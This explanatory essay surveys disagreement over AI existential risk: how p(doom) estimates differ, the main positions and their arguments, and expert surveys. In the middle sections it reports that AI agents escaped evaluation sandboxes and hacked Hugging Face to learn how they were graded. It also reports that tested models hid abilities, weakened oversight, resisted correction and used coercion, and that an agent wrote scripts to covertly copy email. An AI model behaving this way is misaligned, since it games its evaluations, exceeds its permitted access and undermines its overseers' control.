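# Disagreement about the severity of AI risk, and whether it is narrowing

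## What exactly do people disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

AI risk means the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may do, from fraud and discrimination today to the possible extinction of humanity. It became a public subject after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Much of the argument since then has been about frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general systems. Some of the people who build these systems think the technology could kill everyone, while others in the field think the chance of that is negligible.

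The fear of extinction rests mostly on two possibilities. Developers might produce a system that pursues goals they did not intend (misalignment), and people might then be unable to correct or stop it (loss of control). *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) gives a small example from the summer of 2026, when 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Other dangers exist even if AI systems do what their users intend. A terrorist could use one to design a weapon, and a government could use one to make itself impossible to remove.

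People often summarize their view of AI risk as their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists figures from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy down to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. These two clearly disagree, but it is harder to tell how far the people between them disagree, because many of them were answering different questions.

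### Four meanings of "severe"

Someone who calls AI risk severe may mean that an existential catastrophe is likely, that it could come soon, that a particular kind of harm matters a great deal, or that the danger justifies drastic action. Two people can agree on one of these and disagree on the other three.

Likelihood gets the most attention, but estimates of it are also the least well grounded. AI has never wiped out a species, so forecasters have no past frequency to work from. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and points out that nobody has agreed on a method for calculating it. That seems right, but other people can still learn from a hunch what someone believes and roughly how much that person would give up to avoid the outcome. The larger problem is that they learn little else. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on don't use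 p(doom)*, an online discussion of whether to drop the term, compares such a number to an average whose underlying data nobody has seen, since two people can both say "seven" and wrongly conclude that they agree.

People also disagree about timing. A person may think that today's language models will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks), but that AGI will be very hard to control once somebody builds it. That person's probability of catastrophe is low by 2030 and high by 2100. Others now talk about risk in the next few years. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

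People also disagree about which harms matter most. The main concerns are misuse by criminals or states, loss of control, concentration of power in a few hands, and the harms AI already causes. Shendruk puts existing harms first. She cites a public database of more than 1,600 AI incidents, including scams and a self-driving car that struck a child, and argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from them. Specialists disagree too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated risks in several rounds and saw one another's reasoning in between. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, when the organisers asked them to name their top three concerns out of 24, weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%.

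Ratings of concern about AI can mix how bad people think an outcome would be with how likely they think it is. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and noted that they could not tell whether a high rating meant "especially disastrous", "especially likely" or both.

People also disagree about how much action the danger justifies, which doesn't depend on the odds alone. A reader of the commentator Richard Hanania's newsletter argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, since both are far too high and the sensible aim is to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. This is a good argument if cutting the risk requires little sacrifice. If it means giving up medical advances or losing a race to a rival state, the difference between 2% and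 17% may matter a lot, and so may a person's view of AI's benefits.

### Why two p(doom) figures may not be comparable

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) argues that the term has no fixed meaning and that people who use it talk past each other. Some even include nuclear war and climate change. The most confusion comes from differences in the end date, the outcome, and assumptions about whether anyone builds advanced AI and what people do to prevent the catastrophe.

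The end date of a risk estimate is easily lost when other people repeat it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". The L.A. Times reported his words correctly in the body of its article but wrote "this decade" in the summary at the top. Shendruk quoted him in full but wrote "by 2030" a few lines later. The next decade, counted from September 2026, runs to 2036. If the danger were equal in every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year and about 4% over four years, so the shorter deadline makes the claim more than twice as strong as the one Hubinger made. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us.

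The outcome varies just as much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes four endpoints: a disruption or catastrophe from which people recover, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent human disempowerment, and extinction. An event that leaves even a small population alive is not extinction. Permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, since people could gradually hand over control and never get it back. It is also harder to establish, because this requires evidence that people could never regain control.

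Christiano's estimates from April 2023 differ widely depending on the outcome. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover. For the ten years after powerful AI arrives, he gave a 20% chance that most humans die and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. The 46% includes 15 percentage points for futures in which AI never takes over but people ruin things in some other way during a period of very fast technological change, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, more than double his figure for mass death, in the same column as people who may have meant extinction alone.

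The word "catastrophe" has the same problem at a lower level of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, according to IDM, it means more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. In other forecasting studies it means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, so probabilities based on the two definitions aren't comparable.

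A forecast may or may not assume that somebody builds advanced AI. One commenter on King's post suggests splitting p(doom) in two, which for a given end date comes to

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI).

Suppose one person thinks AGI is certain to arrive this century and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another thinks AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving, but a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both have a p(doom) of 10%, but they disagree about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. If AGI then arrives, the second person's p(doom) rises to 50% while the first person's stays at 10%.

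The same effect appears in forecasts of harms short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When not asked to assume rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

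Countermeasures are the hardest of these to specify. Christiano's 22% for takeover included 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, and he meant it as an all-things-considered guess that allows for people trying to prevent it. In the discussion that followed, he said the 15% would be something like 50% if nobody tried to prevent takeover, and that takeover might be 80–90% likely if the neglect went on indefinitely. The same beliefs could therefore have led him to answer 15%, 50% or 80–90%, depending on how much effort the question assumed. He also doubted that "no effort at all" describes a coherent situation, because companies have their own reasons to want AI systems that follow instructions.

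*Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)* discusses a narrower question, the odds of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques", where superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. This is clearer, but one critic in the same discussion objects that developers will use whatever techniques exist when they get there, so the answer may be much higher than the risk a person actually expects. Low estimates can mislead in the opposite direction. Another of Hanania's readers points out that some optimists probably assume governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates depend on regulation and aren't a reason to forgo it.

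Estimates also differ for smaller reasons, including whether people adjust for others' views, who is asked, and how the question is worded. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in June 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he came down to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from one on which AI researchers had given a median of 5%. The organisers had added a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank box, and polled people who chose to attend, more than two years after the researchers answered.

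### What would count as narrowing

A claim that the disagreement is narrowing needs a starting date, and November 2023 is a good one. That month the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Governments had never before met at that level about these dangers. Grace and colleagues also surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that autumn, so we can compare later expert opinion with theirs.

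The claim also needs a definition. Four tests are available, and the disagreement could pass some and fail others:

1. The medians of different groups approach each other.
2. The spread of answers within a group shrinks.
3. People name the same harms as the most important.
4. People support the same action.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median is 5%, but their mean is 17.6% because the 60% answer raises it. The interquartile range, a common measure of spread, runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which here is 2% to 20%. If the same five people later answer 4%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 8%, their median is still 5%, but the interquartile range is now only 5% to 6%. Their answers are much closer together, which readers wouldn't learn from a newspaper that reported only the median.

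A larger survey estimates the average view more precisely even if individuals disagree as much as before, so a more precise estimate is easy to mistake for closer agreement. Grace and colleagues warn that the uncertainty band around their forecast for human-level machines was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because they had more respondents, not because the respondents' views had converged.

A small spread in estimates also doesn't prove that many people reached the same conclusion independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question as the researchers. Even if all 241 had given the same figure, that would have been weak evidence, because such models learn from much of the same text. The same problem applies, to a lesser degree, to people who read the same essays and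 work in the same few buildings.

The tests on harms and action matter because two groups can agree on a probability while having different dangers in mind. Both might say 10%, one thinking of engineered viruses and the other of a machine takeover, and they would then want different laws. Two groups with very different odds might also both want independent inspections of the labs, and for a government that has to pass a bill, that agreement may matter more than the difference in odds.

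### A worked example

Even the distance between two medians can be measured in more than one way. Suppose one group's median starts at 1% and another's at 20%, and some years later the medians are 5% and 25%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

| | Less worried group | More worried group | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
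|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% (odds 0.0101) | 20% (odds 0.25) | 19 | about 25 |
| Later | 5% (odds 0.0526) | 25% (odds 0.333) | 20 | about 6 |

In percentage points the groups have moved slightly apart, while in odds they are about four times closer.

Percentage points are the natural measure for deciding what prevention is worth. If a policy would halve the risk, the less worried group at first thinks it would remove 0.5 points of risk, and the more worried group thinks it would remove 10. Later, their estimates are 2.5 and 12.5. The gap between their estimates of the benefit has grown from 9.5 points to 10, so it may be no easier for them to agree on how much to spend.

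Odds are the natural measure of how much evidence separates the groups. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by a factor equal to how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. To reach the other group's view, the less worried group would have needed evidence with a factor of 25 at the start and about 6 later.

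Each measure leaves something out. A sceptic who moves from one in a million to one in ten thousand has multiplied his odds by a hundred, but for most practical purposes he still thinks it will not happen. In percentage points he has barely moved, although he has plainly changed his mind. Neither measure shows that both groups in the example have become more worried. They could have narrowed the gap in odds by the same amount while becoming less worried.

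## What are the main positions, and what arguments do they rest on?

People who give different odds of catastrophe usually disagree about something more basic, such as whether training can give an AI system the goals its developers intended, or how quickly new capabilities change life outside the laboratory. Six positions cover most of the public debate. Several of the people who hold them have had to explain the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, and their explanations differ widely.

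OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity evaluation in sandboxes, closed environments meant to restrict what a program can reach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) recount in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of the agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

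### Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was worrying about superintelligence long before most AI researchers took the idea seriously, and Nate Soares is its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. They consider this an easy prediction in a field where most are hard, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Their claim depends on how superintelligence is built. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that it would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding".

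The book's case has five steps:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them part by part. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will try to do.
2. Training a system towards a target doesn't make it want that target. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and humans went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
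3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without human interference. A system could kill people without hating them, simply because it had another use for what they need to live.
4. A superintelligence would win the conflict that followed.
5. Developers get only one real attempt. They can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but the methods then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

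A reader who gives each of the five steps a 90% chance, and treats them as independent, gets 59% for the conclusion. The right figure could be higher, because the steps aren't independent: several of them rest on ignorance about how these systems work. Still, reaching "everyone dies" takes a lot of confidence at every step. *Book Review*, a sympathetic essay on the book, says only "probably". Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim complete certainty either. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, they call 99.999% "an insane degree of confidence". They also dislike p(doom) because one number doesn't show whether a person thinks the world can't prevent the catastrophe or thinks it can but won't. And they say that even a 5% chance of killing everybody would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

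The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the fourth step. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), he says he has never seen anyone in this camp explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would cause the death of every human being. He thinks they underestimate people and know little about how wars work.

Yudkowsky usually replies with an analogy to chess, where a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. This is a good reply to someone who demands the exact plan in advance, but it is weaker as evidence that the machine would win. Chess has no hidden information or supply lines, neither player can switch the other off, and an advantage in thinking decides the game. Marcus's objection is also limited. He could be right that people would avoid extinction, but if they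 permanently lost control of their future, that would still be an existential catastrophe.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, developers should keep finding behaviour they didn't intend, and good test results should be a poor guide to what a system does later. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the first prediction fairly well. Musheno notes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that models in staged tests have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight, resisted correction and used coercion. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads), but wasn't sure. If so, this is a small example of developers training for one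 thing and getting another.

None of this shows a system with lasting goals of its own. Musheno says that studies haven't found a released frontier model with a durable objective incompatible with human control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test. No incident so far is much of a test of the claim that developers get only one attempt, since people survived every failure and could study it. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether lessons from such failures carry over to much stronger systems. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, seems right that the book's argument depends on unresolved questions.

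### The risk is substantial, and nobody knows how large it is

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio accept much of the argument above but are less certain of its conclusion. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with Yann LeCun.

Their position starts from the expectation that AI will probably overtake people at most intellectual work, perhaps soon. AI would then be hard to supervise, as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained in a 2023 statement that Yudkowsky and Soares reproduce on their site. Developers shape chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This only works if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and Sutskever expected that people couldn't do so reliably for systems much smarter than themselves.

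Hinton and Bengio also worry about what capable agents will do to finish a task. An agent usually does better if it controls more of its surroundings and nobody turns it off, so it may seek control even if nobody gave it that aim. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell therefore asked an audience in India in November 2026 how people can keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

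Their last premise is uncertainty, which makes this a separate position. In 2023 Bengio said he had spent weeks asking people to convince him not to worry and that nobody had managed it. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2011 that the risk of extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Hinton called Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade "not unreasonable" when the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about it in September 2026, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

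People in this camp think prevention is possible but that companies won't manage it on their own. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Russell's view that companies can build safe AI but won't do so without regulation, because they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that political will, international coordination and heavy investment could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That is his good case, and it is still above the level of risk at which Yudkowsky and Soares would shut down the field.

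Critics reply that "we can't rule it out" is true of too many things. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that aliens might land tomorrow and decide to wipe out humanity, yet nobody worries about it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They say precaution can be warranted, but a government needs a stronger justification to restrict activity because of anticipated harms, especially if it has less restrictive ways to deal with the danger.

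The comparison with aliens is weak because people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build AI, and AI agents have already broken into a company. Russell calls the Hugging Face attack a "significant loss of control" and adds that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. But Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI loss of control*, complain that even people who write about loss of control at length don't first establish what control is. A United Nations scientific panel has since defined loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Hugging Face attack in July arguably met that definition for some days. An existential catastrophe would require people never to regain control, and nobody knows how often a temporary loss of control becomes permanent.

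It is hard to say what evidence would refute this position, because most news is compatible with a risk estimate between 10% and 90%. The incidents of 2026 count in its favour, because its holders had warned that agents would get around restrictions in pursuit of ordinary tasks. Several years in which capabilities rose and control methods kept up would count against it.

### AI is a normal technology

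Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, set out the best-known alternative in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. "Normal" is a misleading word for what they mean, since they count electricity and the internet as normal and expect AI to matter on that scale. They mean that people should treat AI as a powerful tool that they can keep under control, and stop treating it as a new species. The argument goes like this:

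- **Capability is only the start of a long chain.** Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so transformative effects take decades. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, for example, but patients still wait for clinical trials.
- **Benefits and harms arrive with deployment.** This gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene after somebody has built a capable system.
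- **The main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI.** A system that improves its own design doesn't thereby gain permission to run a hospital or a power grid.
- **People can control AI without aligning it.** Alignment means giving a system the right goals. Control means restricting and monitoring what it can do, so that bad goals do less damage.
- **Resilience is therefore the best general defence.** Societies should prepare to absorb shocks and adapt to them, because they can't predict which ones will come. Drastic restrictions could make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

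AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's theses, including that adoption will be slow, that progress has speed limits, and that control is sufficient without alignment. The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very fast. Its contributor Scott Alexander was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor said so little about this process, called recursive self-improvement. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, that Alexander was talking past them and that recursive self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world.

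There is some truth in that, but his objection to setting aside "speculative" risks is a serious one. The original essay describes what its authors see as the median outcome, without assigning probabilities. A median forecast can be right and still leave a 10% chance of disaster, which is why people who expect their house not to burn down still buy insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that resilience is the insurance. That works for cyberattacks and epidemics, because a prepared society recovers from them, but it doesn't obviously work for a harm that kills everyone.

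In their more recent writing, they test the theory against events and are unusually open about their mistakes. In the September 2026 essay on the incidents, they say they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI abilities would be, and so how fast systems could improve at particular skills such as hacking.

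The point about development seems to me more damaging than they allow, because it concerns the central claim of their theory. A year earlier they had summarised the thesis by saying that risks are realised when companies deploy AI, "not when it is developed". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks protected nobody. Their view of control has also shifted. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. They now say that known methods would have stopped this attack, but that controlling more capable agents will take serious investment and isn't a solved problem.

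Other parts of the theory have matched events better. Narayanan and Kapoor expected trouble to become visible gradually, and the rogue agents of 2026 did attract attention while they were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. If dangerous behaviour keeps appearing this early, societies may have time to respond.

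Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement produces a break with the past. This claim is weaker than the 2025 version, which was supposed to hold even if AI improved itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report early tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so this evidence may soon be outdated.

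They have made other falsifiable predictions. In 2025 they predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that won more arguments than expert humans, or raised more money for charity, would be evidence against the second prediction but wouldn't strictly refute it, because donors may not be acting against their interests.

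### Fears of an AI takeover are overblown

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which works on alternatives to today's dominant approach to AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yann LeCun has ‘zero concerns’ about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. His argument rests on claims about what AI can do and what goals it would have.

The claim about ability is that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, won't lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun says they don't understand the physical world well enough, and that AI needs a new kind of system that can anticipate what will happen next, as people do. He also expects gradual progress in many fields, so he thinks no machine could suddenly appear and rule everyone. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reported that LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that present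 systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. This is a large exception, because much of AI research is mathematics and software.

According to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026), one of LeCun's central premises is that the urge to dominate is a biological trait that intelligence alone doesn't produce. He argues that humans and chimpanzees compete for status because evolution made them social animals, and that nobody has to build the same drive into a machine. He says developing AI will be safer than building a jet if engineers set proper safety standards.

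He explains the Hugging Face attack similarly. He says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes. He calls such incidents totally preventable.

Hinton and Russell could accept most of that description, so it doesn't work well as a reply to them. They claim that a system can do great damage by pursuing an ordinary task in a way its designers failed to foresee, not that machines will be ambitious. Agents that break into another company to get a better score are a fair example. LeCun would reply that engineers should build better sandboxes. They should, and known precautions would apparently have been enough to prevent the July incident. But he also says that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If that's true, it is a reason to doubt that the labs will prevent the next incident, even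 if it is preventable.

LeCun's argument about language models is also less reassuring than it appears, because it concerns when very capable AI will arrive and who will build it. He wants to build such AI himself by a different method, so any reassurance about that system has to come from his views on motives and engineering.

Low estimates of AI risk that rest on AI being unable to do hard intellectual work are harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Institute offers a million-dollar prize, and in October released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman, a mathematician who works on black holes, thinks that many of the claimed results are correct.

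Klainerman remains a sceptic for a different reason. AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms used to train its own underlying language model. He argues that this is very far from a process that sustains itself without people, and compares it to the synthesis of life, where chemists have made many components but never a living cell. Present AI also works towards objectives that people supply, and he asks what objective would have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution. This is a good question about scientific genius, but a system might be dangerous without inventing anything like calculus, as the agents in July were.

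Kaplan thinks even more highly of the technology and has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet he calls existential risk from AI a made-up danger that people learned from films.

### Marcus doubts the technology and wants strict rules

Marcus and LeCun draw very different conclusions, although journalists often group them together because both have spent years criticising language models. Marcus told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that government should review AI systems for safety before companies release them widely, roughly as it does with medicines.

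His reasons have little to do with extinction. In the September 2026 essay he says that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks, but that people needn't worry about it killing everyone by 2030. He thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually, and denies only that machines are trying to take over now or will be in the near future. He is alarmed instead by the companies, which he regards as arrogant. He finds it terrifying that their staff believe the technology could kill everyone and justify working on it anyway.

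On this view, unreliable technology in the hands of powerful, careless companies is a good reason for regulation. Doubts about language models strengthen the case for it, since people come to harm when they rely on systems that don't work as advertised. The 2026 results weaken one version of those doubts, because they show that a system can be unreliable in daily use and still solve problems that mathematicians could not. They don't weaken his complaint about the companies, which the July attack supports.

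### Extinction talk draws attention away from present harms

Some critics object to the whole question. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google; the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works there; and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied that the harms of "so-called AI" already exist and are caused by people and corporations. They named worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Bender and Hanna developed the case in their 2025 book *The AI Con*.

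They start from the view that people cause these harms and can be held accountable for them. Saying "the AI might decide to kill us" leaves out the company that built it. They add that stories about all-powerful machines help the companies by presenting them as the makers of something awesome and the only people qualified to manage it. Because public attention is limited, they argue, legislators who focus on hypothetical machines have less time for underpaid data workers or faulty welfare algorithms. Prospect's article makes the same case about the autumn of 2026. It criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who build AI must know best about its dangers, and quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

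This explains a good deal about the news, but it is a much weaker argument that the danger isn't real. A company can benefit from a true warning, as a smoke alarm maker benefits from true warnings about fire. It has also become harder to believe that the warnings are insincere. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone and that this isn't marketing. Marcus, a critic of the companies, thinks at least some of them are sincere.

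Most of the critics' case doesn't depend on their charge that the warnings are insincere. Marcus argues that investors put in billions more each time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone, an effect that would occur whether or not the speaker meant it. LeCun, however, thinks such talk is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Neither offers much evidence, and the warnings may affect investors and the public differently.

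Critics in this group have often also had a low opinion of what AI can do. AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against that opinion, but the critics' argument doesn't depend on it, because scams, surveillance and exploitation don't require AI to be weak. If anything, more capable systems make the question of who controls them more urgent. The Hugging Face attack fits the critics' argument better than they might expect, because one company's badly secured experiment harmed another company, and the people responsible are easy to identify.

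Some critics think even calling AI "normal technology" concedes too much. The writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. From the other direction, *AI is not normal technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wishing it were true.

### These views don't lie on a single line

As the table shows, how worried someone is about AI risk does not reliably indicate how much regulation they want.

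| | Extinction or takeover | Danger they stress | Response they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Loss of control | Stop building towards it |
| Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Substantial, very uncertain | Loss of control | Caution and regulation |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Give no probability | Specific threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Resilience, better control, company liability |
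| LeCun | Negligible | A few companies controlling the information people see | Open systems, rules for uses of AI and not for research |
| Marcus | Not by 2030 | Harms today and concentrated power | Strong regulation |
| Gebru, Bender, Hanna | Reject the framing | Exploitation and corporate power | Accountability for companies |

Marcus and LeCun both dismiss extinction from AI in the near future, but they disagree about regulation. LeCun's main fear is that a few companies will control AI. Gebru and Bender share this fear, but they see those companies and their critics quite differently than he does.

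Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan replace the line with a two-axis chart. One axis measures how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society, and the other how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who expect the same superintelligence and fear it. Other people take the bottlenecks seriously and want to protect existing institutions from disruption. The three place themselves high on both axes, which favors their own view, but the chart captures something that p(doom) misses. It leaves out the question of who holds power, which Marcus, LeCun and the present-harms critics care about most.

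People who think the risk is low can therefore still want strict rules for AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan and LeCun all describe the July attack as primarily a security failure. LeCun concludes that competent engineers can fix the problem and opposes a slowdown, while Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be legally liable for whatever their agents do.

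## What probabilities do AI researchers give, and have they moved?

The people described so far are famous partly because they argue forcefully, so their views may not be typical of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has better evidence about the wider field from its surveys of researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues ran, closed about a week before the Bletchley summit. The latest dates from December 2024, although AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026.

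Between those two surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad rose five percentage points, from 5% to 10%. Saying it "doubled" makes the change sound much larger than it was.

### Whom AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2022 survey it wrote to a random half of those who had published there the previous year, and 738 answered. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and 2,778 people answered. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else, which suggests that the 2023 results can still be compared with earlier years. Almost all the questions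 were also identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

In 2023 the organisers sent the survey to 18,459 working email addresses. They described it only vaguely, so that its subject wouldn't affect who took part, and offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment brought in more responses. About 15% replied, which is normal for a large survey of experts.

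According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The 15% response rate for 2023 excludes addresses that didn't work. Including them makes it about 14%, so the rate fell slightly less than it seems.

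AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time instead of following the same people. A higher median can therefore mean that researchers changed their minds, that the new year's authors think differently from earlier ones, or that worried people became more willing to answer. Researchers at the frontier labs are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at these venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds the usual warnings that optimists are more likely to take part and that answers shift with the wording.

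### Four questions about the worst outcome

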